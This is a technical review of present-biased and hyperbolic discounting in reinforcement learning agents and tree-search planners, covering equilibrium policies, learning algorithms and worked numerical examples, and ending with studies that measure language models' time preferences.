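Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, works out the best plan for a resolute agent with these weights. Seen from the start, rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 have weights σγ, σγ² and σγ³. The factor σ is common to all of them, so it cannot change how the agent ranks plans for those steps. The best continuation is therefore whatever an exponential agent with the same γ would do. Present bias affects only the first action, which sets an immediate reward at full weight against later rewards shrunk by σ. The value of that action is

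r(s, a) + σγ × the expected exponential value of s′,

where the exponential value assumes the best behaviour from s′ onwards. The best plan thus needs one rule for the first step and a single stationary rule for all later steps, and neither rule needs to be random. A hyperbolic resolute agent has no such shortcut, because the ratio between its successive weights changes at every delay.

Eshwar also states a broader theorem, that any policy, even one that changes over time, has the same present-biased value as some policy with one rule for the first step and another for all later steps. This is true from any single starting state but not from all of them at once. Suppose an agent can collect a reward in a room that is one step from one starting point and two steps from another. A policy that collects the reward at step 2 but not at step 1 has a positive value from the farther point and zero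 value from the nearer one. A policy with a single later rule must act the same way in the room at both steps, so it cannot match both values. The result about the best plan still holds because it follows directly from the weights.

### Two tables

Eshwar's algorithm keeps two tables of values, Z and Q. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, the algorithm makes two updates:

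Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + α[r + γ × (the highest Z-value in s′) − Z(s, a)]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[(1 − σ)r + σZ(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

α is a small step size. The first update is ordinary Q-learning, so Z becomes the exponential table. The second moves Q towards (1 − σ)r + σZ, the weighted average of the two exponential learners' values. The agent takes the best action in Q at the first step and the best action in Z from then on.

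According to Eshwar's convergence theorem, both tables approach the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Eshwar only sketches the proof, but the result is unsurprising because ordinary Q-learning is known to converge and the second table follows the first. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that updates every action in every state in each round, which in practice requires a simulator that can start from any state.

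The experiments used a shop that can stock at most two items. An item costs 5 to buy and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 a day to hold. Daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the algorithm learned the same policy as an exact calculation. Under this policy, the shop orders one item on the first day if its shelf is empty and otherwise nothing. On every later day it fills the shelf to two. For an empty shelf, the value of ordering one item is 11.38 and of ordering two is 10.55 in the present-biased table, compared with 33.75 and 34.50 in the exponential table.

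### The same numbers, with and without a reversal

For the gym rewards of −1, −16 and 30, with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.98, the algorithm would converge to these values:

| Action | Exponential table Z | Present-biased table Q |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | 12.13 | 5.57 |
| Exercise, once a member | 13.40 | −1.30 |
| Go home, at either step | 0 | 0 |

The exponential value of exercising is −16 + 0.98 × 30 = 13.4, and the present-biased value is 0.5 × (−16) + 0.5 × 13.4 = −1.3.

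An agent that uses Q once and then Z buys the membership, because 5.57 is more than 0, and then exercises as planned, because 13.4 is more than 0. Its preference does not reverse. An agent that uses Q at every step also buys the membership, but then goes home, because −1.3 is less than 0. This agent's preference reverses. It is naive in the strict sense, because each entry in Q is the value of an action followed by the best plan from there, and the agent abandons that plan one step later. Unlike the separate-rule hyperbolic learner, it does not overvalue buying, because only one learner makes a forecast, so 5.57 is the true value of the best plan.

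An agent that reverses its preferences and one that never does can therefore have the same learned numbers and the same σ. They differ in which table the program reads, and when. To be resolute, the program must also store the fact that the first step has passed. If a restart erased that record just after the agent bought the membership, the agent would go home even though it was designed to be resolute. The clock-based weights of Moghimi and colleagues would have the same effect as switching tables, since they remove the learner with a discount factor of 0 after the first step, leaving only Z.

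In the shop example, a program that used the present-biased table every day would order one item whenever the shelf was empty, always planning to start filling the shelf the next day. At the stated prices and demand, it would earn 2.8 a day on average, compared with 3.8 for a shop that fills its shelf every day.

### Each step as a separate player

A sophisticated agent cannot use either table, because both assume that it will later behave like an exponential agent. In the gym example it would go home at the second step, so the correct value of buying is −1. To find a sophisticated agent's policy in general, researchers treat the agent at each step as a separate player, or "self", in a game. A policy is an equilibrium if no self can do better by changing its own action while all later selves follow the policy. If this holds at every step and in every state, including states the agent never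 reaches, the equilibrium is called subgame-perfect.

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) applies this idea to tasks with a fixed last step and explains why policy iteration, a standard method, fails. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to actions with higher values and repeats. With exponential discounting, no switch lowers any state's value, but with present bias, a switch that helps one self can harm another. If the gym agent's policy changes from going home to exercising, the value of buying at the start rises from −1 to 5.57, but the value at the second step falls from 0 to −1.3.

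Lesmana and Pun's alternative, backward policy iteration, starts at the last step and chooses the best action in each state. It then moves back one step at a time, evaluating each action given the later choices it has already revised. A change counts as an improvement if it benefits the self that makes it, and later selves take priority over earlier ones. Lesmana and Pun prove that the procedure ends at an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. The algorithm must track what each future reward is worth to each earlier self, which takes a good deal of bookkeeping. They tested versions that learn from simulated experience, using an investment problem in which the agent dislikes variance. The inconsistency in that problem comes from the treatment of risk, so the test does not measure how well the method handles discounting.

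If the last step is fixed and there are finitely many actions, an equilibrium always exists, and there can be more than one only when actions tie. Huang and Zhou (2017) prove in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* that the equilibrium is unique when the agent decides only when to stop and collect a payoff. Under their definition, the agent stops if there is a tie.

Lesmana and Pun argue that an equilibrium policy is often preferable to a resolute one because events may differ from what the agent expected when it made its plan. But a complete plan already allows for different outcomes, so their argument applies only if the agent's model of the environment was wrong, in which case the equilibrium policy needs revising too. An equilibrium policy has a clearer advantage when the agent cannot commit to its first plan, but it does not guarantee a good outcome. In Eshwar's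 shop, ordering one item at a time is also an equilibrium, because if the later selves will do so, the present self values ordering one item at 9.36 and ordering two at 8.58. A sophisticated agent could therefore earn the same 2.8 a day as the naive one, although it would correctly predict those earnings.

### Why a deterministic equilibrium can be missing

In a task without a last step, there may be no equilibrium in which the agent always takes the same action in the same state. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example with discount parameters σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. In state 2, the agent collects a reward of 17 and returns to state 1. In state 1, it can either go straight to state 2 for no reward, or take a reward of 2 but have only an even chance of moving to state 2.

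Taking the 2 is worthwhile only if state 2 is not much better than state 1. It gives up half the gap between their exponential values one step later, at a weight of σγ = 0.4, so the agent should take the 2 when the gap is below 10. The gap depends on what the later selves do. If they always go straight to state 2, being left in state 1 means only a short delay, so the gap is 9.44 and the present self should take the 2. If they always take the 2, the delay is likely to be longer, so the gap is 10.71 and the present self should go straight to state 2. In both cases the present self does better by doing the opposite of its successors, so neither rule is an equilibrium.

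Choosing at random resolves the problem. If the later selves choose each action half of the time, the gap is exactly 10 and both actions are worth 18, so the present self has no reason to deviate. The agent needs to randomize only when σ is between about 0.467 and 0.529. With a smaller σ it always takes the 2, and with a larger σ it always goes straight to state 2.

An agent with exponential discounting never needs to randomize. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, point out that if a random mixture of actions is optimal for such an agent, always choosing one of the best actions in each state is equally good. But in the two-state example, a present-biased agent that settled on either action would change the gap and make the other action more attractive.

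A problem can also have more than one equilibrium. In an example from Huang and Zhou, the agent can stop at any step and collect a reward of 1 in state 1 or 2 in state 2. If it waits in state 1, it has an even chance at each step of moving to state 2 and staying there. The discounting is present-biased, with σ = 7/12 and γ close to 1. At γ = 0.99, waiting in state 1 is worth 1.14 if the agent's later selves will also wait for the 2, but 0.87 if they will stop at the next step in either state. Stopping immediately is worth 1, so the agent's best choice in state 1 is whatever it expects its later selves to do there, and both policies are equilibria.

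Huang and Zhou prove that such stopping problems have at least one deterministic equilibrium if d(i)d(j) is never more than d(i + j). Hyperbolic and present-biased discounting both satisfy this condition. Under further continuity conditions, one equilibrium is at least as good as every other from every state, so it is a natural choice for a sophisticated agent. Their method for finding an equilibrium starts from "stop everywhere" and repeatedly replaces the policy with the best response to it. In this example "stop everywhere" is already an equilibrium, so the method stays there and never reaches the better one.

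Their result covers only a single, non-negative payoff that arrives when the agent stops, so it does not cover the procrastination task discussed earlier, which gives a reward of −10 when the agent does it and +20 one step later. As before, neither "always act" nor "never act" is an equilibrium with σ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99. There is a randomised equilibrium in which the agent does the task with a probability of about 0.0047 at each step, and acting and waiting are both worth 1.88. This agent predicts its own behaviour correctly but still puts off a worthwhile task for about 210 steps on average.

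### Proving that a random equilibrium exists

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with random choices, which they call "relaxed", exists for a wide range of discount functions. They assume finitely many states, a continuous range of actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that vary smoothly with the action.

The main difficulty is that a best response can jump. In the two-state example, it switches from one action to the other as soon as the gap passes 10. Bayraktar and colleagues smooth out the jump by adding a bonus of λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, where entropy is a measure of how random the choice is. The best response is then unique, and it makes each action's probability proportional to

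e^(value of the action/λ).

These probabilities change continuously with the values of later states, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is the best response to itself. As λ shrinks to 0, a sequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the original problem.

The proof requires the discount weights to have a finite sum. Present-biased discounting with γ below 1 meets this condition, but the full hyperbola does not. In the procrastination task with γ = 1, which violates the condition, any constant chance of acting, however small, makes it certain that the agent will eventually do the task. Waiting is then better than acting, so even a constant random choice cannot be an equilibrium.

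Random disturbances to rewards can have the same smoothing effect. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that a stationary equilibrium exists for a sophisticated present-biased decision-maker when each option's value has its own random component at every step. The decision-maker never deliberately randomises, but its choices vary between occasions that look the same to an observer who cannot see these components.

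*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* proves that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists when the discount factor changes from step to step, but that computing one is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This result does not show that the present-biased case is equally hard.

### Whether learning settles on an equilibrium

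Eshwar and colleagues propose what they describe as the first algorithm to learn a sophisticated present-biased policy without a model of the environment. It keeps one table of values, W, and one of action probabilities. The update moves W(s, a) towards

r − (1 − σ)γr′ + γW(s′, a′),

where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy and r′ is the reward it yields. The middle term is a correction. W(s′, a′) counts r′ at full weight, but one step earlier r′ should count for only σγ, so the update subtracts the excess. Meanwhile, the algorithm makes actions with higher W-values more likely. It updates the probabilities much faster than the values, so the policy always stays close to the best response to the current W.

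Eshwar and colleagues prove that if both tables converge, the policy is an equilibrium and W holds its correct values, but they do not prove that the tables converge. In the two-state example with σ = 0.5, their analysis of the average direction of the updates suggests that W moves towards the values of the half-and-half policy. The algorithm found several equilibria in a small inventory problem.

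Bayraktar and colleagues had left open whether repeated best responses converge, even with the entropy bonus. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, show that convergence depends on how strongly the agent discounts. They first extend the existence proof to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. They then study a form of policy iteration that repeatedly evaluates the current policy exactly and replaces it with the best response under the entropy bonus.

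Their convergence theorem covers discount functions that are averages of exponentials with factors no larger than some ρ₀. For present-biased discounting, the factors are 0 and γ, so ρ₀ = γ. If ρ₀ is small enough, the equilibrium with the entropy bonus is unique, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most

θ = ρ₀C₁ / (λ(1 − ρ₀C₀)),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the problem, and both θ and ρ₀C₀ must be below 1. The policy after n rounds is also an approximate equilibrium of the original problem, without the bonus. The most that any self could gain by deviating is bounded by a constant multiple of λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1) times the initial error, with larger gains allowed in states where rewards can be larger.

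Lowering λ has opposite effects on the two parts of this bound. It brings the problem closer to the original one but increases θ. For a given ρ₀, the guarantee fails once λ is too small, so more rounds alone cannot bring the policy arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the original problem. In a six-state test with equal shares of the factors 0.85 and 0.10 and λ = 2.5, the change from one round to the next shrank roughly exponentially.

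With weak discounting, the procedure can fail completely. In Cao and Wang's counterexample, the agent receives a penalty of 2 at every step until it leaves a bad state. At each step, it chooses its probability a of leaving, which adds a penalty of 4a. The discount function is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, which is almost the same as present-biased discounting with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and λ is 0.01. If the later selves will almost certainly leave, being in the bad state at the next step has a discounted penalty of about 3. That is less than the penalty of 4 for leaving now, so the present self stays. If the later selves will almost never leave, the discounted penalty is about 51, so the present self leaves.

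Policy iteration therefore alternates between the two extremes, with an average chance of leaving of about 0.9998 in one round and 0.01 in the next. Cao and Wang prove that it settles into this two-round cycle when it starts from values of zero. An equilibrium exists in which the average chance of leaving is a little under one half, but the procedure never reaches it. A program that stopped after a fixed number of rounds would return one of the two extreme policies, depending on whether that number was odd or even.

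## Agents that plan by search and plan again at every step

The learning methods above produce a whole policy in advance, whereas chess programs and many other planners start planning only when they have to act. They simulate possible futures from the current state, find the most promising sequence of actions, take only its first action, and then search again from the resulting state. This routine makes a planner naive if it discounts by delay with a non-exponential function.

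Take the choice between 10 and 16 again, with k = 1, one step before the 10 becomes available. The search tree includes the later moment of choice, but the search counts delays from the root of the tree, so it produces a plan to wait for the 16. One step later, a new search starts at the moment of choice, and the agent takes the 10. This error arises without anyone programming a false belief about the agent's future behaviour, because the first search uses the current step's weights to predict a choice that the agent will make with the next step's weights. Lattimore and Hutter formally define the resulting behaviour as the "mixed policy", under which the agent acts at each step t by the policy that is best under the weights of step t.

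*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions, which fits the naive planner. As with the recursion of Evans and colleagues, a programmer could make the same search sophisticated or resolute by changing how it counts delays. A sophisticated search takes more bookkeeping because it needs two values for each branch, one to predict the choice and one to judge it from the root.

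Some programs save time by reusing the part of the previous search tree below the action they took. This does no harm under exponential discounting. Under other discount functions, the stored values still reflect delays measured from the earlier step, so the agent may behave partly like a resolute agent, which sticks to its earlier plan.

### A reward of 1,000 that stays one step away

Lamont and colleagues tested a planner of this type that knows its environment exactly, so its choices depend only on its discounting and its search. At each of 200 steps, it can take a reward of 4 or advance along a chain. Six advances in a row earn 1,000, but taking the 4 sends the agent back to the start. An agent that always advances earns 33,000 over the run, while one that always takes the small reward earns 792.

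The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. In the exponential and hyperbolic runs, it sampled 10,000 futures of up to ten steps before each action. It sampled most often from branches that had done well so far, with a bonus for branches it had rarely tried.

To detect inconsistency, Lamont and colleagues extracted a plan from each search tree by following the highest-valued action at every point. They then checked whether the agent's next action matched the plan from the previous step. They did not compare it with older plans because the later actions in a plan are unreliable when the search stops after ten steps. They acknowledge that an action can pass this test and still depart from an older plan.

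With exponential discounting, the test found no inconsistent actions at any γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. With hyperbolic discounting, k ranged from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2, and the test found inconsistent actions only at k = 1.8, where there were 200. At that value, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and start along the chain at the next step, so it never started.

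### What an exact planner would do

Two actions over ten steps give only 1,024 possible sequences, so these results are easy to check without sampling. The table shows the exact hyperbolic value of three ten-step plans, with the 4 filling any steps the chain does not use.

| k | Start the chain now | Take 4, then start | Take 4 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 |
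| 3 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 |

An exact planner would start immediately at every k the researchers tried. It would procrastinate only above k = 8.1, where one more reward of 4 is worth more than receiving the 1,000 one step sooner. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore cause endless procrastination in this environment, but should not at k = 1.8.

The full version of the paper also reverses the effect of k. It reports that the agent took the small rewards for k up to 1.8 and pursued the large one at higher values, although a larger k means steeper discounting. Lamont and colleagues' published conference abstract reports the opposite, so the full version probably has its inequality signs swapped. The abstract settles the direction of the effect but not the location of the threshold. Even with the signs corrected, the reported plans don't match the best ones. Above 1.8,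 the agent apparently planned to take the 4 at all ten steps, but taking the 4 once and then starting the chain is worth more at any k.

### Errors in the search

The runs with exponential discounting suggest that the search caused the problem. At γ = 0.4, starting the chain is worth 10.3 and taking the reward of 4 at every step is worth 6.7, but the agent always took the 4. At γ = 0.5, the exact values are 31 for the chain and 8 for the repeated reward, but the agent switched erratically between them. The researchers attribute the switching to a small difference in value, which is inconsistent with these figures.

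Tree search can easily miss a reward at the end of a chain. It usually estimates the value of an unfamiliar branch by playing on at random, and an agent that has advanced once has only a 1 in 32 chance of making the next five advances this way. At k = 1.8, that chance contributes about 3.1 to the estimated value of advancing. Taking the 4 first contributes 4, plus about 1.3 for the chance of completing the chain from the next step. The other terms are the same for both actions, so the wrong action starts with the higher estimate, and the search has to rely on a small exploration bonus to correct this.

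In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) study the extreme form of this problem. Their agent advances along a chain of length D without reward and can leave at any point for a reward that shrinks as it advances. They prove that the search rule used by AlphaGo and its successors can lose an amount of reward that grows doubly exponentially with D before it settles on the best path. This shows that early exits can keep a search from settling on the best path for a very long time, but the bounds do not predict what happened in Lamont's chain, which is short and has a huge final reward.

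Search error could also explain the perfect score of 200. The agent returns to the same state after each reward of 4, so it faces the same search problem each time. If the search is biased towards "one more, then start", the agent will repeat the mistake and the test will count a new inconsistency at every step, even if the agent discounts exponentially.

In the power-discounting run described earlier, the agent's slowness to pursue the large reward may have a related cause. The weight on an immediate reward falls from 1 at step 1 to below 0.01 at step 100, while the exploration bonus stays the same size. The researchers lowered the bonus for this run because they expected it to overpower the shrinking values. As the bonus grows relative to those values, the search spreads its samples more evenly and becomes more likely to find the reward of 1,000, so the agent may therefore have become patient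 because its search improved.

Search error does not fully explain the procrastination. With the same search settings, the agent reliably pursued a large reward with a discounted value of 78 at γ = 0.6 but apparently ignored one with a discounted value of 91 at k = 2. The program may have applied weights that differ from the published formula. The code is public, so rerunning it beside an exact planner would show whether the weights or the search caused the procrastination.

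### A cut-off is a discount function

A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead has the sliding cut-off described earlier, so it can change its plans even with perfect search and no other discounting. With a lookahead of 3, it counts only rewards at delays of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the agent can have 10 at step 3 or 16 at step 4, and need not choose until step 3. At step 1 it counts only the 10, so it plans to take it. At step 2 the rewards are unchanged, but it now counts the 16 as well, so it plans to wait.

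Adding exponential discounting within the lookahead doesn't stop the plan from changing. With γ = 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and then 0, so the ratio between successive weights is constant until the cut-off, where it falls to zero. At step 1, the agent values the reward of 10 at 9.03 and gives no value to the 16, which is beyond the cut-off. At step 2, it values them at 9.50 and 14.44, so it switches to the later reward of 16, whereas a hyperbolic agent switches from the 16 to the 10.

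Hutter notes that chess programs commonly use such a moving horizon and that it can produce agents that "change their mind". In the extreme case, Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a lookahead of 2 keeps postponing its departure forever and earns nothing. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because most games do not reward postponement in this way, but they give no measurements to support this.

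Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, find the same inconsistency in investment decisions that look a fixed time ahead. They also explain why making the agent sophisticated helps little here. To predict tomorrow's choice, the agent must consider everything it will see tomorrow, including one day beyond today's horizon. Predicting the next day's choice adds another day, and so on, until the agent is planning over the whole future and no longer has a horizon. Planning over the whole future would not make a hyperbolic agent consistent, because it already sees all the rewards and its weights on them still change.

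Cohen and Elliott therefore propose a weaker standard than consistency, called dependability. A plan is dependable if the agent's later changes never make the outcome worse than the original plan would have, judged by today's values. They show that moving-horizon decisions can meet this standard under certain conditions on the available plans. In the example above, the plan was dependable because the agent planned for 10 and gets 16. Lattimore and Hutter's agent fails the standard, since it planned to leave with 2/3 and gets nothing. The results differ because Cohen and Elliott assume a final date. With a deadline, Lattimore and Hutter's agent would leave at the last step with more than it had planned.

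An agent can also look ahead on some occasions and not on others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a discount factor γ together with a separate probability ω that the model considers only the next step. If an agent averaged the values from the two kinds of planning, it would weight later rewards by (1 − ω)γ^t, which is present-biased discounting with σ = 1 − ω. With ω = 0.4 and γ = 0.95, an agent that instead switches between the two kinds takes an immediate reward of 10 over a later 16 on 40 per cent of occasions, while a present-biased agent with σ = 0.6 takes the 10 every time.

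### Values at the edge of the search

Planners often reduce the effect of the cut-off by adding an estimate of the reward beyond it. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a controller that optimises its total reward over a short horizon H and uses a well-chosen terminal reward to represent the long term. In many modern programs, a neural network learns this estimate.

With exponential discounting, the planner removes the inconsistency by adding γ^H V to the discounted rewards inside the horizon, where V is the value, under the same γ, of the best behaviour from the last state in the search. The total then equals the full exponential value whatever H is. In the example with a lookahead of 3 and γ = 0.95, V is 16 for the branch that waits. At step 1 that branch is worth 0.95³ × 16 = 13.72, against 9.03 for the reward of 10, so the agent plans to wait from the start. This agrees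 with Cohen and Elliott's general proof that values from Bellman's equation, the recursion behind exponential value learning, always lead to consistent choices.

The estimate need not be exact, since any boundary value above 10.53 leads to the right plan here. If the network estimated 10, the agent would plan at step 1 to take the reward of 10, then change its plan at step 2, when its search reached the actual reward of 16. This change corrects a mistaken estimate and isn't evidence of how the agent discounts, though from outside it looks the same as a reversal caused by discounting.

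Other discount functions need a further condition. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, point out that value recursions require

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every u between s and t.

This is also the condition for attaching a single value at the search boundary. Clock-based discounting meets it if the value estimate takes the time into account. Hyperbolic discounting by delay does not, which is also why the usual Q-learning update fails for it. With k = 1, a reward two steps away has a weight of 1/3, but two successive one-step weights multiply to 1/4.

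A hyperbolic planner could instead store values for many discount factors at the search boundary and combine them, as the hyperbolic learners do. This would improve its estimate of distant rewards, but the planner would still reverse its plans.

### Switches that were in the plan

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, solve planning problems in continuous time for an agent that uses clock-based weights. The agent faces a constant but unknown risk of termination, and it lowers its estimate of that risk the longer it survives, as in the earlier survival argument. A neural network learns the value of each state at each time by fitting an equation that the true values must satisfy.

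In the investment problem, the agent receives income at a steady rate and can either spend it for an immediate reward or invest it and collect interest for as long as the agent survives. The agent's chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t)³. Unlike the ordinary hyperbola, this curve keeps the total value of a steady reward finite.

The trained agent spends at first and invests later because the longer it has survived, the longer it can expect to survive. An agent that has survived to time t can expect to survive for a further (1 + t)/2. Ignoring a cap on the account, a unit of income invested at interest rate i is therefore worth i(1 + t)/2, compared with 1 if the agent spends it. At an interest rate of 0.5, investing becomes better after time 3, but the chance of surviving that long is only 1 in 64. The exponential agent in the comparison has a constant risk of 3, the hyperbolic agent's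 initial estimate, so it always expects to survive for another 1/3. It never invests, because the interest rate cannot exceed 1 and an invested unit is therefore worth at most 1/3.

Schultheis and colleagues call the switch from spending to investing a preference reversal, but the agent could have predicted it at time 0, when it already ranked investing at time 4 above spending at time 4. An agent that restarted its discounting at every moment would instead keep spending forever at an interest rate of 0.5, because it would always plan to start investing three units of time later.

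Their second problem has the same structure. A point moves along a line with a small reward on the right and a reward up to six times as large at the far left, and moving incurs a small penalty. The agent follows a single time-dependent plan. Unless it starts close to the large reward, it first goes right and stays there until its estimate of the risk has fallen far enough, then crosses to the left. For starting points in the middle, the plan also includes a period when staying still is best, because it is too late for a trip to the right to be worthwhile and too early to risk the longer trip to the left.

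### Planning around a fixed later policy

Ko and Huh's method plans afresh at each decision, with delays counted from the present, but is designed to produce sophisticated behaviour. First, it trains a neural network on many simulated runs to increase their discounted return, which produces a rough policy. Then, each time the agent must act, the program holds this policy fixed and simulates what would follow from the current state. It calculates how much a small change in the state would add to the return, averages this over many simulations, and picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state. This last step applies Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical condition for optimal control that does not need a value recursion.

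An ordinary search fills in later actions with whatever looks best under today's discount weights. Ko and Huh's second stage fills them in with the frozen policy, so the agent chooses its current action in response to a forecast of its later ones. The chosen action will be close to the sophisticated one if the frozen policy is close to an equilibrium, but if the policy is far off, the agent responds well to the wrong forecast. In their theorem, the bound on the final error accordingly grows with the error that remains after the first stage.

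The experiments cover three kinds of discounting. In the first, the weights follow a survival curve, so an ordinary optimum exists, and the second stage reduced the policy error from 0.038 to 0.015 in one setting. In the second, an agent with delay-based hyperbolic discounting divides its wealth between consumption and investment. The error in its consumption rule fell from 0.232 to 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best competing method. The third lets k vary with time, and the improvement was again large. The tasks differ in other ways, but the smaller improvement with survival weights makes sense. With those weights, the first stage already optimizes a single consistent objective, whereas with delay-based hyperbolic weights the objective changes with the starting time, so the second stage has more to correct.

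These figures measure distance from a reference policy. Ko and Huh do not count how often any of the competing methods abandons a plan. Their method also needs a differentiable simulator, either built by hand or learned from data.

### Planners with learned models

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the planners a model of their environment. Systems such as MuZero learn the model they search, so their plans can also change because the model may predict a state differently once it is near. We found no test from 2025 or 2026 that measures preference reversals in such planners, though one may exist.

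The closest recent work, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), examines plans inside a network that has no explicit model of its environment. The network controls an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, which squares the agent would enter and where it would push each box. Together these predictions form a plan, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering it.

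A researcher could in principle compare such a plan with the agent's later actions, as Lamont and colleagues did with their search trees. But Bush and colleagues found that the network also revises its plan while it is still computing, for instance by dropping a short route that turns out to be blocked. The researcher would have to separate these corrections from changes caused by discounting.

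## Time preferences of language models

The learners and planners discussed so far have discount functions written into their programs. A large language model, a network trained to predict text and then tuned to follow instructions, has no such function to look up. Researchers instead infer how it discounts by asking it to choose between rewards, nearly always sums of money, offered at different dates.

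### From choices to a curve

Suppose a model has to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in twelve months. The researcher raises the later sum in steps and records how often the model picks it. If the model picks each option half the time when the later sum is $1,500, that sum is the indifference point, and the weight on a twelve-month delay is 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. The researcher repeats this with other delays to get more points on the discount curve, then fits the exponential and hyperbolic formulas to them. Long delays are best for telling the two formulas apart. An exponential curve through the twelve-month point predicts an indifference point of about $7,600 at five years, while a hyperbola through it predicts $3,500.

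Fitting a discount curve to a model's answers works only if the model values money less the later it comes and prefers some money to none. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) therefore first tested nine models on both conditions, and only three passed. The researchers then offered those three a choice between $1,000 at delays from one month to 50 years and smaller immediate sums, and fitted a hyperbola to the answers. All three discounted more steeply than people do.

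### Hyperbolic fits in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared how well exponential and hyperbolic discounting fit language models' choices. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. They estimated the indifference point for each delay, then measured the error between each formula's best-fitting curve and the resulting discount weights. They excluded from the main analysis models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

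The hyperbolic curve fitted the data for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely, while the exponential curve fitted poorly. More capable models, as measured by scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

The trend therefore describes only the models that answered consistently. The range of offers may also have mattered, because it made steep exponential discounting harder to measure than steep hyperbolic discounting. An exponential discounter whose weights halve every year would want $32,000 in five years to give up $1,000 now, more than the largest offer. A hyperbolic discounter with the same one-year weight would want only $6,000.

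Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve can't establish that, because a hyperbolic curve can still fall steeply. With k = 1 per month, a reward five years away has less than 2 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

Trouble with arithmetic accounts for part of the hyperbolic shape of discounting in people. It is unlikely to explain the shape in language models, because more capable models should then look more exponential, but they look less so. Imitation fits the trend better, since a larger model can reproduce more exactly how people answer such questions. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the values of larger models converge because their training text overlaps, though they did not test this for discounting.

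### Answers that form no curve

A year later, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that a group of open models, most of them small, made much less orderly choices. The models chose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, with sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. The researchers fitted a surface that gives the probability of waiting as a function of the premium (the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one) and the gap between the dates.

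A model that discounts should require a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the fitted surfaces did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the premium needed for indifference fell as the wait grew, even though the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected increase most clearly.

These results do not contradict the hyperbolic fits, because a model like Qwen3-4B would probably have failed the consistency check of Mazeika and colleagues. They also cannot show which discount curve is right, because the method assumes a hyperbola and only estimates its steepness. In the fitted surface, the premium needed for indifference is a linear function of the gap t, c + kt, so the implied weight on the later sum is 1/(1 + c + kt), which is the hyperbolic formula when c is zero. Some questions delay both sums, but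 the fit treats a choice between today and two weeks from now the same as a choice between two and four weeks from now, so it cannot detect present bias.

Instructions can affect a language model's time preferences more than delays do. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between a sooner and a later payment and asked at which question they would first switch to the later one. The answer implies a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. The prompt told the models to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, so a fully responsive model's discount factor would shift by 0.33, the full range.

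Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, came close to that. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer on every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and the smaller of two Llama models varied widely. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose later payments when given the role of a finance minister and earlier ones when placed in a disaster, so a discount factor measured this way depends on the prompt as well as the model.

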